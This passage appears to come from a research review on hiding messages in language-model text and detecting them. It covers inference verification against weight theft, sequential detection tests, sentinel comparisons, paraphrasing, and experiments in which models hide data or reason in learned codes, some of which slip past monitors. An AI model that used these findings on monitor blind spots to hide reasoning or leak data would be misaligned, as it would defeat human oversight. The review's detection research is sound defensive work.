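Meteor hides more bits where the model is less certain of the next token. But no perfectly secure scheme can hide more bits per token, on average, than the entropy of the model's distribution. In the four-token example, the entropy is 1.65 bits, so a 16-byte message needs at least 78 tokens. If the model gave one token a probability of 95% and another 5% at every step, the entropy would be 0.29 bits and the message would need at least 447 tokens. If the model always writes its most likely token, the entropy is zero and a perfectly secure scheme can't hide anything.

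## What can a monitor check besides the text?

An operator can take away the encoder's choice of tokens without making the text predictable to its readers. A program that draws tokens at random normally calculates its random numbers from a starting value called the *seed*. Anyone who knows the seed, the prompt, the settings and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), such as the operator, can repeat the calculation and find which token should have come next at almost every step.

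The warden in Simmons's story could only read the letters, but a company that runs a language model also has the weights and the prompts, and it can record the seeds. It can also give one text to several models and compare how much it helps each one, or reword a text and see what difference that makes. Such checks can expose some messages even when a proof shows that they leave no trace in the text's statistics.

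### Recomputing a model's output

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) develops a form of *inference verification* to protect a model's weights from theft. In its scenario, an attacker has taken over the server that runs the model and hides the weights in the model's ordinary answers. The server is the encoder, and the receiver is an accomplice who sends it prompts. The provider can't close this channel by withholding the answers, because its customers are paying for them.

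To see how verification works in the soup example, suppose the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes "hot" if it is below 0.6, "cold" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "salty" if it is higher. If the seed gives 0.3, a program that hides nothing writes "hot". An encoder that preserves the model's distribution might use a different number and write "cold". Word frequencies would not reveal the change, but an operator who knows the seed can see that 0.3 should have produced "hot".

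Recomputation is not exact. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends, among other things, on how many requests the server is handling at once. The model's probabilities therefore vary slightly between runs, which can change the chosen word if the random number falls near the border between two words.

Rinberg and colleagues describe several scores, one of which allows for this by centering a bell curve on the recorded number. Each word's score is the share of the curve that falls within that word's stretch. The table assumes a standard deviation of 0.002 and a verifier that accepts any word that scores at least 1%.

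| Recorded number | Score of "hot" | Score of "cold" | Score of "salty" | Words accepted | Most bits hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.598 | 84% | 16% | 0% | 2 | 1 |
| 0.950 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 |

If the verifier would accept any of A words, the encoder can convey at most log₂ A bits by choosing among them. About 1.9% of random numbers fall close enough to a border for two words to pass, so the encoder can hide at most 0.019 bits per word on average without failing the check. A perfect scheme could hide up to 1.3 bits per word from a monitor who didn't know the seed, about 70 times as much.

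The software that Rinberg and colleagues tested instead uses the seed to calculate a random bonus for each possible token, adds the bonus to the model's own score for that token, and writes the token with the highest total. The verifier recreates the bonuses and estimates how likely it is that rounding errors gave the token in the answer the highest total. It doesn't have to generate the answer again, because the model can calculate its scores for every position in the finished text in a single pass, which is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generation.

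A server could supply a *zero-knowledge proof* that it ran the model correctly, but the proof takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2. Several methods that need less computation compare fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. A match shows that a text is consistent with the model, but not that the model's random draws produced it, so an attacker could write any text and calculate matching fingerprints afterwards.

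### What the operator has to trust

The encoder in this scenario controls every answer that leaves the server, and its accomplice can choose the prompts. The operator therefore needs a trusted log and a separate trusted computer that the attacker can't reach. The log records every prompt, answer and seed, and the computer recomputes a random selection of the answers that the attacker can't predict. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the attacker has no other way to send data out, such as through the timing of messages.

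Their description of the threat also lets outsiders choose the seeds, but a later list of assumptions rules this out. The scheme needs that restriction because an attacker who could choose the seed could pick one that produces the desired words, and every token would pass.

The operator can recompute a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1% of answers carry a payload, a sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one that does, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. Whether the operator recognises these answers depends on how much each one deviates from the recomputed text.

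A more basic limit is that verification compares the server's output with that of a trusted copy of the model, so it can't expose a message that the model itself generates. If training has led the model to encode messages in its word choices using a private code, the copy will produce the same words when given the same seed. Rinberg and colleagues' method guards against tampering with the system that runs the model, and they explicitly exclude attacks in which the model reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour.

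### How much verification leaves to the encoder

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They gave the models 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and let them write up to 500 tokens in reply. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the verifier gave about 0.1% of honest tokens the worst possible score, a mistake that a threshold alone couldn't fix.

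The researchers therefore added a rule based on the model's ranking of the tokens. A token that fails the likelihood check counts as "suspicious" if it is among the model's top-ranked tokens, for example the top eight, and "dangerous" otherwise. With a cutoff of eight, a suspicious token can carry at most log₂ 8, or three, bits.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the combined rule limited hidden information to less than 0.5% of the traffic. If a provider sends out a terabyte of text a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The one-day figure assumes that all of the server's traffic is stolen data, but fluent text carries less. Arithmetic coding with GPT-2 hid four to five bits per token, roughly a quarter of the bits needed to specify one token from the whole vocabulary. The same limit would slow such an encoder by a factor closer to 50.

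The false positive rate is less clear. It is below 10⁻², or 1%, in the paper's abstract, but 10⁻² percent, or one in 10,000, in its list of contributions. The difference matters because the rule judges single tokens. If false alarms were independent, the rule would flag 99% of honest 500-token answers at a rate of 1%, and about 5% at a rate of one in 10,000.

The mathematical results show that if the verifier would accept N different answers to a given prompt and seed, one answer can carry at most log₂ N hidden bits. They also limit the false positive rate, but that limit falls below 100% only when the threshold is so lenient that the payload limit no longer restricts the encoder. An operator therefore has to measure the false positive rate on honest traffic.

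The encoder is more restricted if the receiver doesn't know the seed. In the experiments, rounding made more than one next token possible at only about 2% of positions. If each of these positions allows two tokens and the encoder has little time to search for favourable answers, it can hide at most slightly more than 0.02 bits per token. Rinberg and colleagues caution that an attacker might find prompts that produce more of these positions.

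An operator can respond to a failed check without accusing anyone. Rinberg and colleagues suggest regenerating the answer before sending it, or slowing down the accounts and machines that produce the most suspicious tokens. A failed check can also reveal a software fault, so checking has some use even if nobody is trying to steal anything.

### Testing after every response

Rinberg and colleagues deliberately leave open how to combine the scores of many tokens. A patient encoder can change so few tokens that no single answer stands out, which is the problem pooled steganalysis addresses. If the monitor instead raises an alarm whenever one token crosses a threshold, an honest server will eventually trigger it. Ordinary statistical tests have a similar weakness when the monitor repeats them after every response. A false positive rate of 1% applies to a single test, so the chance of at least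 one false alarm grows with each repetition.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, designed a test that can run indefinitely while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1%. The test starts from *mismatches*, tokens that differ from the one the seed prescribes. A mismatch alone is weak evidence, because 41% to 87% of honest responses contained at least one, depending on the model.

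Honest mismatches are concentrated in near-ties, where the two highest totals of score and bonus are almost equal. The recomputed token differed roughly 10% to 40% of the time in the closest ties, but less than 0.1% of the time where the gap between the totals was widest. The monitor therefore checks, for each of seven thresholds, whether a response contains a mismatch with a gap above that threshold.

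Before monitoring starts, the operator measures how often honest responses trigger each check and calculates a cautious upper limit q on that rate. The evidence for each threshold starts at 1. After every response, the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ · (A − q),

where A is 1 if the response triggered the check and 0 if it didn't. The number λ determines how strongly the evidence reacts, and the monitor sets it using earlier responses only.

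Suppose q is 10% and λ is 4. A response that triggers the check multiplies the evidence by 4.6, and any other response multiplies it by 0.6. If honest responses trigger the check 10% of the time, the average factor is 0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6, which is 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. If an encoder triggers the check in half of its responses, the evidence grows about 2.8-fold every two responses.

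The monitor averages the evidence over the seven thresholds and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. If evidence builds up at only one threshold, it has to reach about 1,400 there, which takes around 14 responses in the example. The guarantee works as it would for a gambler who starts with one dollar and never gets better than fair odds, whose chance of ever holding 200 dollars is at most one in 200, or 0.5%, however long the game lasts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the possibility that q is too low, which gives the total of 1%.

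The researchers tested the method on four models, using streams of 250 responses. They first tried an encoder that doesn't know the seed and hides 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token. The test raised an alarm on every stream from this encoder, after a median of 6 to 14 responses, and never on an honest stream. They built the 1,000 streams per setting by resampling recorded responses, so the lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems, and support for the 1% limit on false alarms comes from the proof.

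For comparison, they applied the rule of Rinberg and colleagues, with an alarm at the first dangerous token. This flagged none of the stego streams and all of the honest ones. The encoder used only highly ranked tokens, which are classed as suspicious rather than dangerous under that rule, while rounding errors in honest streams occasionally produced a dangerous token. A stream of 250 responses contains tens of thousands of tokens, so a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 tokens would usually be enough to flag it. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed this alarm rule, so the comparison is stronger evidence for pooling than against their token scores.

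An encoder with access to the seed can restrict its changes to near-ties, where mismatches also occur without a hidden message. The table gives the share of streams the test flagged within 250 responses, at three payload sizes per model.

| Model | Smallest payload | Medium payload | Largest payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 bits per token | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
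| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

The last two models have noisier calculations, with more mismatches at wide gaps even when no message is hidden, which makes the encoder's mismatches harder to detect. Both models send each token through only some of their parts, so a tiny rounding difference may change which parts they use. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues offer this explanation for the noise as a hypothesis, because four models are too few to separate it from other differences.

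The researchers used only 125 honest responses to set the rates, which also limits the test. Even if none of them had triggered a check, the method would have to allow for up to 5.6% of honest responses triggering it, so an encoder that triggered it less often would go unnoticed.

The test missed a payload of 0.03 bits per token on Qwen3-30B-A3B. At that rate, an attacker hiding data in a terabyte of text a day would need almost three years to steal a one-terabyte model, assuming four bytes per token. Stealing a 128-bit cryptographic key would take only about 4,200 tokens. Verification can therefore make stealing a whole model very slow, but it offers little protection for a short secret.

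The guarantee also requires future honest traffic to resemble the calibration traffic. New kinds of prompts or a software update can change how often near-ties occur. This is awkward when outsiders choose the prompts, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that the operator may have to recalibrate the test.

### Comparing what different readers can do with a text

A code that the model itself has learned requires a different kind of check. Anwar and colleagues start from the fact that a hidden message normally serves a purpose, so it should improve what its receiver can do. They give the text to the suspected receiver and to a *sentinel*, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code, and compare how much it helps each of them with a task. For each model,

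help = (average score with the text) − (average score without it).

The *steganographic gap* is the difference between the two:

gap = (help to the receiver) − (help to the sentinel).

The normalised gap is the gap divided by the help to the receiver. Suppose a text raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%. The text helps the receiver by 40 percentage points and the sentinel by 10, so the gap is 30 points. The normalised gap is 0.75, which means that three quarters of the help is available only to the receiver. Subtracting each model's score without the text keeps a receiver from looking suspicious just because it is better at the task.

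When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, it is both encoder and receiver. Anwar and colleagues studied this with a puzzle about a series of coin flips, in which the model must work out which side is up at the end. They trained one model normally and two to use codewords in their reasoning. The small code used "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The large code also allowed "East" for heads and "West" for tails. The researchers then gave each model's reasoning to the receiver and the sentinel and asked each for an immediate answer.

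| Receiver | Sentinel | Help to receiver | Help to sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large code | No code | 52 points | about 4 points | 0.92 |
| Large code | Small code | 52 points | 37 points | 0.29 |
| Small code | No code | 50 points | about 15 points | 0.70 |
| No code | No code | 35 points | 34 points | 0.01 |

The gap was close to zero when both models were the same and large when the sentinel had none of the codewords. But it didn't depend only on the number of codewords the sentinel lacked. In both middle rows the sentinel lacked two, yet the gaps were 0.29 and 0.70. A sentinel that already has "Sun" and "Moon" can apparently make much better use of a text that also contains "East" and "West".

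A monitor also needs to know that the test doesn't flag every unusual pattern. To check this, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on each loan from the summary alone. In the training data, every English applicant was rejected and every Welsh applicant was accepted. Decisions based on income and expenses would have matched the data only 70% of the time. Training penalised any mention of nationality but rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants.

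The trained model matched about 90% of the decisions, so its summaries evidently conveyed the forbidden information through their tone. But the original, untrained model predicted the decision from the summaries just as well as the trained model, with about 88% accuracy. The summaries helped the untrained model by about 22 points and the trained model by about 11, so the gap, the trained model's gain minus the untrained model's, was negative. Neither model could work out the applicant's nationality from the summary.

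Anyone can read a code based on tone, so the test correctly found nothing secret. The summaries still passed on a decision based on nationality, so a text can be harmful even when the test finds no gap. In an earlier study of the same task, a model trained for much longer developed a private code that gave it an advantage over an untrained model. The model that Anwar and colleagues trained did not develop such a code, so their experiment tests only whether the method avoids flagging an open one.

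### When the comparison can mislead

The test works only if the monitor can give the same text to both models and observe their decisions in a safe setting. A model's written reasoning usually meets both conditions. The hidden information must also affect those decisions during the test. If the receiver stores it and acts on it months later, the test will show no difference between the two models.

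The choice of task matters just as much. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues disguised reasoning with a simple letter substitution that left the digits unchanged. The gap was near zero when the task was to find the answer, since the digits were enough, but it rose sharply when the task was to tell whether the reasoning mentioned being tested. Testing a monitor on arithmetic would therefore show little about whether it could detect hidden instructions to sabotage a program. Anwar and colleagues recommend a set of tasks that covers the specific harms the monitor is meant to detect.

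Finding a comparable model is harder than picking a strong one. A sentinel that is too weak may fail to understand open reasoning, which creates a gap even when the text contains no code. In the coin-flip test, a sentinel that spent longer on the text worked out the codewords more often, and the gap shrank. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher, other GPT-4.1 models made better use of the text than the newer GPT-5 did. The other GPT-4.1 models may share habits with the trained one, or GPT-5 may have stricter safeguards. Testing several sentinels helps, because a gap that persists with all the capable ones is less likely to come from a difference in ability.

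The receiver could also pretend not to understand by deliberately doing worse with the text, which would reduce the measured help and close the gap. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is harder than it sounds, because a receiver that ignored its own reasoning would look odd. The receiver would have to match the sentinel's performance without knowing which sentinel the monitor uses.

The gap is an average over many tasks, so it can't identify an individual stego text. If all four accuracies are near 50% and their errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is about 1/√n for n tasks. With 400 tasks, that is five percentage points, so the monitor could mistake the effect of a code that helps on one task in 20 for chance. But a single hidden bit can produce a wide gap if it decides the answer, even when the encoder preserves the model's distribution exactly.

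In all of these experiments, the researchers had taught or added the codes themselves. The results show that the gap responds to a known code, but not how often it would flag an ordinary model whose reasoning is merely terse or idiosyncratic.

### Rewording as a test

A monitor can also look for a code by removing it and checking whether anything useful disappears. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used a version of this test. Researchers collect a model's written reasoning and have another model paraphrase it. They then train one copy of a simpler model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. If the exact wording carried useful hidden information, the copy trained on the paraphrases should do worse.

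*Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that, on a set of mathematics problems, training on paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as training on the original, which suggests that hidden content played no significant role there. The results were slightly worse when the researchers paraphrased the reasoning in separate pieces, which made its style less consistent.

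Anthropic has since included the test in some *system cards*, the documents in which it describes a model's safety tests. Its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section called "Ruling out encoded content in extended thinking". According to Anwar and colleagues, no other leading developer had publicly reported such a test by April 2026.

Several later cards, including those for Claude Mythos 5 in June, Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, have no section with that title. The June card describes the model's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than before. Dense reasoning isn't necessarily coded, but a paraphraser is more likely to drop an important step from it.

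The test can falsely indicate a hidden code if the paraphraser drops a real step, because the second copy then learns from worse explanations and does worse on the problems. The same can happen if the paraphrases contain every step but are harder to learn from. Piecemeal paraphrasing gave slightly worse results, which shows that the way the text is reworded can affect performance.

The test can also miss a code. A paraphrase may preserve the hidden information, so that both copies receive it. Or the simpler model may be unable to learn the code from the available examples, so that neither copy benefits, even if the code is useful to the model that invented it. In both cases, the two copies would perform equally well. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the result depends on the paraphraser and the training as well as on the reasoning itself.

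Comparing the receiver with a sentinel avoids retraining but needs a suitable task and sentinel. The two tests make different mistakes, so agreement between them would be stronger evidence than either result alone.

### Rewording as a defence

An active monitor can use paraphrasing as a defence as well as a test. Paraphrasing works even against codes that leave no statistical trace, as long as they depend on exact words. But it suits only text whose wording doesn't matter much, and some codes survive it.

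Paraphrasing a model's reasoning as it works would be a more direct defence, because the model would have to continue from the reworded version. In a comment on the 2025 post, a reader described the result of an exploratory attempt as bad news. A drop in performance would be hard to interpret, however, because either the paraphraser's mistakes or the loss of a hidden code could cause it.

Anwar and colleagues tried to make paraphrasing reveal the hidden content instead of destroying it. They trained a small model to reword the coin-flip reasoning, rewarding it for a smaller steganographic gap and penalising it if the receiver's answer changed. Because of the penalty, the model could not succeed by deleting the useful information and had to make it clear to the sentinel.

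The trained paraphraser almost eliminated the gap while keeping the text as useful to the receiver as before. A paraphraser trained only to keep the answers right did not achieve this. In this case, the task was clear and the code had four words. To use the method elsewhere, a monitor would need to measure the gap on a task that depends on the hidden information, so whoever runs it would already need a good idea of what the model might be hiding.

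## How well can current language models hide messages?

Nearly all the codes described so far came from researchers, who built them into a program or taught them to a model. A language model could also hide a message by itself, by choosing words that both answer a question and encode the message. How well it does this depends on what it has to hide and where it gets its code.

In *message passing*, a model receives information and hides it in a text for another reader, often a second copy of itself. *Steganographic reasoning* is harder because the model has no finished message to copy. It has to solve a problem step by step inside a text about something else, reading each hidden result back to work out the next. A model with tools could instead run an encoding program, such as one of the schemes that keep a model's word probabilities exact, and its own skill with words would hardly matter.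 *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 paper by Rippin and colleagues, *Tool use enables undetectable steganography in multi-agent LLM systems*. The main evaluations have models write the text themselves, so they don't measure what a model could hide with tools.

A model may hide a message because a prompt tells it to, because it was trained to, or spontaneously. Most of the evidence concerns instructed or trained models. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) cites one account from 2025 of AI systems attempting hidden communication in actual use. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) states that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model.

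### Passing a message to another reader

Karpov reports that GPT-4 transmitted a secret in up to 26% of attempts in a 2024 study by Motwani and colleagues. Zolkowski and colleagues found evidence in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025) that newer models could also pass hidden messages when instructed to.

Karpov gave 34 models an everyday question to answer and a sequence of digits to hide in the first letters of their sentences. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. With four digits to hide, it got 92% of the digits right, and the whole sequence right in 54% of trials. With 16 digits, it got 29% right and never got the whole sequence right. Averaged over all lengths, accuracy rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 45% for Opus 4.1 and 55% for Opus 4.5.

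Opus 4.5 also hid every sequence of eight single-digit numbers perfectly, but only three sequences were possible. The numbers went up in equal steps, so they had to run from 0 to 7, 1 to 8 or 2 to 9. A receiver who knew this would learn at most 1.6 bits from eight sentences.

A hidden message can fail to get through because the encoder didn't hide it properly or because the receiver couldn't read it. Tailor and colleagues separated these two failures in October 2026. They had three models write 7,200 texts, each hiding a short phrase under one of six rules. The model that wrote each text then tried to read the phrase back. A separate program, which was given the phrase, checked whether it could be reconstructed from the text.

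| Model | Phrases the model read back | Phrases the program confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 53% | 49.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89% | 71.0% |

The program confirmed 168 phrases that the receiving model had missed, about 4% of all the phrases it confirmed. A study based only on the receiver's answers would count these as failures, although the message was in the text and a better reader might have found it.

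In 706 texts, 675 of them by Gemini, the phrase appeared in a form that the rule had not specified. Before Tailor and colleagues extended their program to cover such forms, it confirmed only 42.8% of Gemini's phrases, the lowest share of the three. The extended program still found no trace of 946 of the 4,821 phrases that receivers recovered. The receivers may have read forms that the program doesn't cover, or guessed.

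A model may guess a short English phrase rather than decode it. When the researchers edited 58 texts so that the hidden phrase changed by one letter, Gemini returned the original phrase in 44 cases and the edited one in only four. It probably corrected what looked like a spelling mistake. Guessing this way wouldn't help with a random password, so success with phrases may overstate how reliably a model could pass on a key.

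Models also differ greatly in how well they read hidden messages. Given the same 158 texts and the same rules, Gemini read 157 of the hidden phrases, GPT-5.4-mini read 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 read one. On another set of 72 texts, instructions on how to extract the hidden symbols raised Haiku's score from 5 to 57. A monitor that can't read a message may therefore only need instructions for extracting it.

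Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, studied models trained to leak secrets from their prompts through their answers. With earlier schemes, a classifier could recover the secret every time. Their scheme made the secrets harder for a classifier to recover, but also raised the share that arrived intact from 17% to 30% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 24% to 43% for a Ministral model of the same size.

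In October 2026, Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues asked a frontier model, Claude Fable 5.1, to hide 50 short messages in drawings instead of text (*How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?*). Although nobody had agreed on a code, 33 of the 50 drawings used the same basic method. The researchers show five drawings as examples of different methods, and a new session of the model could read four of them. Shared habits like this might let copies of a model communicate without a key, but a monitor with the same model can use them too.

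### Codes that models learn when their reasoning is penalised

*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) used supervised training to teach a model to reason in a code. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) showed that a code can also emerge without anyone supplying it. Skaf and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model, on a coin-flip puzzle like the one Anwar and colleagues used to measure the steganographic gap. The model earned a reward for the right answer and lost some of it whenever its written reasoning named the side of the coin.

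In successful runs, the model replaced the two forbidden words with unrelated letters and reasoned as before. To check that it relied on the letters, the researchers started its reasoning with the same letter for every puzzle. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they inserted the same opening without the letter, accuracy stayed at 98%.

In a second task, a model with seven billion parameters answered questions about characters in stories and lost reward for naming them. It began to use substitutes for the names, even for names it had not seen in training. It had evidently learned a general way of avoiding names rather than a fixed list of replacements.

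These models were not prompted to hide anything, but their training directly rewarded them for avoiding certain words. Even so, only one of three final coin-flip runs succeeded within six hours. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, an earlier report on the same work, reports that the model repeatedly either failed to discover a useful code or found some other way to exploit the monitor.

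The monitor in these experiments only searched for forbidden strings, so any word missing from its list could pass. It would also raise constant false alarms on ordinary prose, since one list for a multiplication task included "and" and "by". Evading such a monitor is weak evidence that a code could evade a reader. Karpov calls this kind of result *ciphered reasoning*, because the symbols are visible and questioning the model could reveal their meaning. Skaf and colleagues call it steganographic because they define hiding relative to a particular monitor, and they note that a stronger one might detect the code.

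### Reasoning inside an ordinary answer

The first apparent success at steganographic reasoning was small. Zolkowski and colleagues had GPT-4.5 keep track of a direction through a series of changes while hiding its steps in an unrelated answer. With one code, it answered correctly about 75.6% of the time, compared with 72.1% when it hid nothing.

Schulz and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on seven models of similar ability, because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. The instructions for hiding also explained the puzzle more fully than the comparison prompt did. Adding that explanation to the comparison prompt raised the accuracy of six of the seven models by 3.6 to 8.3 percentage points. With this fairer comparison, only GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-235B still gained from the code, by 3.7 and 5.3 points in a larger follow-up. But the hidden letters in their answers matched the correct steps less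 often than they would by chance, so the code can't explain the gain. Schulz and colleagues suspect that the instruction made the models work through the puzzle one step at a time.

Karpov looked for hidden reasoning in five newer models: Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. The hidden problems were sums, equations and mazes that each model could usually solve by reasoning openly but not by answering immediately. A further baseline had the models write 400 full stops before answering, because extra tokens alone can let a model do more computation.

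A trial counted as a success if the model got the hidden answer right, the monitor detected nothing, and both baselines failed on the same problem. No model succeeded in more than 11% of trials on any type of problem, and the rate was usually zero. Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems with the full stops that it failed to solve covertly, and it solved none covertly that it failed to solve with the full stops. When models did solve many of the hidden problems, the monitor generally caught them, often because they had started to reason openly. Most of the responses that the monitor missed hadn't solved the hidden problem.

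Schulz and colleagues compared message passing and steganographic reasoning under the same conditions. The hidden task was a running calculation, and the model had to record each intermediate result in the formatting of an unrelated answer. For message passing, the model was given the results and only had to record them. The table shows how many steps of supervised training on worked examples of one such task each model needed to record 95% of the results correctly.

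| Model | Message passing | Steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,200 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not within 10,000 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not within 21,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | not within 2,000 |

All six models learned to reason in an undisguised code within 200 steps. Steganographic reasoning combines this skill with message passing, which the models had also learned, but they still had difficulty combining the two. With reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-35B learned message passing in about 100 steps, but after 760 steps of training on steganographic reasoning it recorded only 69% of the values correctly, where guessing would give 50%. It got the first value right, but its accuracy was close to chance from the third value on. Schulz and colleagues think the model worked out the first few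 values internally and merely copied them into the text. They tentatively suggest that the task is hard because the model must read the last value, compute the next, encode it and continue the visible answer all at once.

### A task with many arbitrary choices

The results were very different when the visible task contained many arbitrary choices. Schulz and colleagues asked models to try a series of random ways to pack a bag and report the best one. Since nobody expects a reason for each attempt, a model can hide a calculation in the attempts without affecting the answer.

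Given only instructions and examples, GPT-5.5 got a 24-step calculation right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately. None of the other eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, could maintain the code for all 24 steps. Qwen3.6-35B learned a nine-step version through reinforcement learning within about 20 training steps.

A larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, learned the nine-step version and reached 100% accuracy by training step 30. The prompt described the code, but the accuracy reward depended only on the final answer, so the model learned to encode the intermediate values correctly without being rewarded for it. However, it did not hide the code well. The monitor's suspicion score averaged 5.2 out of 10 and was still around 4 when training stopped, above the researchers' limit of 3 for inconspicuous text.

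To test whether models used the hidden values, the researchers changed one and let the model continue. In two of the reinforcement-learning runs on the packing task, 84% and 71% of the later values reflected the error, so the models were mostly using the values they had hidden. Schulz and colleagues warn that real transcripts of AI agents contain many similar choices, such as the names of variables in a program.

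### What the monitors caught, and how often they were wrong

Schulz and colleagues also measured how often their monitor, GPT-5-mini, flagged innocent text. The monitor wasn't told the code and looked for anything that didn't serve the visible task. The table gives the share of texts that scored above 3. A program added the codes to existing answers, so the figures measure the monitor's performance rather than any model's skill at hiding messages.

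| Text | Answers to maths questions | Openings of chatbot answers | Full chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden data | 6% | 5% | 1% |
| Data in the spacing | 6% | 7% | 3% |
| Data in bold, italics and similar markup | 9% | 24% | 36% |
| Data in added interjections | not tested | 67% | 80% |
| Data written openly at the start | 96% | not tested | 98% |

The monitor detected obviously out-of-place material well, but it flagged text with data hidden in its spacing hardly more often than innocent text. Even when the data was in the markup of full answers, only about one in 280 flagged answers would be a stego text if one answer in 10,000 were. Schulz and colleagues point out that a monitor given the code could decode the formatting directly.

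These tests did not include the packing task, for which the monitor had different instructions. The false positive rate is therefore unknown in the one setting where steganographic reasoning worked well.

In Karpov's results for three frontier models, the monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed the hidden number sequences in at least 88% of the texts it judged. It missed about 99% of those in which Claude Opus 4.5 had hidden single-digit numbers, even though its instructions mentioned patterns in first letters as a possible sign. Karpov does not report how often the monitor flagged ordinary answers.

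A monitor that counts the first letters of sentences might do better than one that reads for meaning. The code used only ten letters, which Karpov estimates begin 55–60% of English words. If ordinary sentences start with these letters about as often as words do, each sentence of a perfectly encoded text adds about 0.8 bits of evidence, and 13 sentences give 10 bits. This requires knowing the ten letters, but not which digit each one represents.

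Tailor and colleagues report monitoring results as a supplement and caution that the results depend on the observer and on the innocent texts used for comparison.

### Refusals and a test based on transfer

A model that refuses to hide a message may still be able to hide one. Claude Opus 4.7 returned empty answers in Karpov's preliminary test, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 55% of its trials with number sequences. In six trials, it refused and then hid part of the sequence. Schulz and colleagues left Claude models out of most of their prompting tests because the models often refused, but the packing task did not trigger refusals.

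Further training can get around a model's refusal, but Schulz and colleagues had the budget for reinforcement learning only on small and mid-sized models. They tested frontier models by prompting alone, the weakest of their three methods. Neither their experiments nor Karpov's included Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra.

In December 2026, Shiromani and colleagues proposed an indirect test of whether a model is capable of steganographic reasoning, in *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*. The test would use transfer, the effect that training on one task has on performance at another. Models can learn to pass messages and to reason in an open code without being able to combine the two, so transfer from either skill alone would not be enough to show this capability. A positive result would also not show whether the model ever hides its reasoning in use.

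## Which detection assumptions hold when the encoder knows the monitor?

Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the monitor knows everything about the hiding method except the key. A language model that has read about steganalysis, or that learns which of its messages got through, may also know a lot about the monitor. An *adaptive encoder* changes its method in response to a detector it knows. It may know only the detector's general design, see the detector's verdicts on its own texts, or have a complete copy of the detector. Most published accuracy figures for text come from tests on encoders that did not adapt.

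Tests of an adaptive encoder differ in what the monitor may do in return:

- A *frozen* detector stays the same while the encoder adapts to it.
- A *retrained* detector learns from examples of the encoder's new output before the test.
- A *secret* detector keeps something from the encoder, such as its threshold or the measurements it uses.
- In a *repeated* test, both sides respond to each other over several rounds.

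An encoder that adapts to a frozen detector can look safe in that test but be exposed when the detector is retrained in response. Image steganography researchers have reported both results side by side for years. For example, *CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography* (2018) compares a detector that is unaware of the adaptation with one that is aware of it. Few papers on text steganography report both.

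### Adapting to a frozen detector

Dimgba and Williams ran the most explicit test of this kind on text. They measured their detector's accuracy and also placed it between an encoder and a receiver. A small language model reworded every answer that the detector flagged, and the receiver then tried to read the hidden message.

When the model reworded every answer, it destroyed 103 of 104 messages hidden in synonyms. When it reworded only flagged answers, it destroyed one message at a strict threshold that flagged one of 104 innocent answers. With a looser threshold, it destroyed 72 messages but also reworded 35 of the innocent answers.

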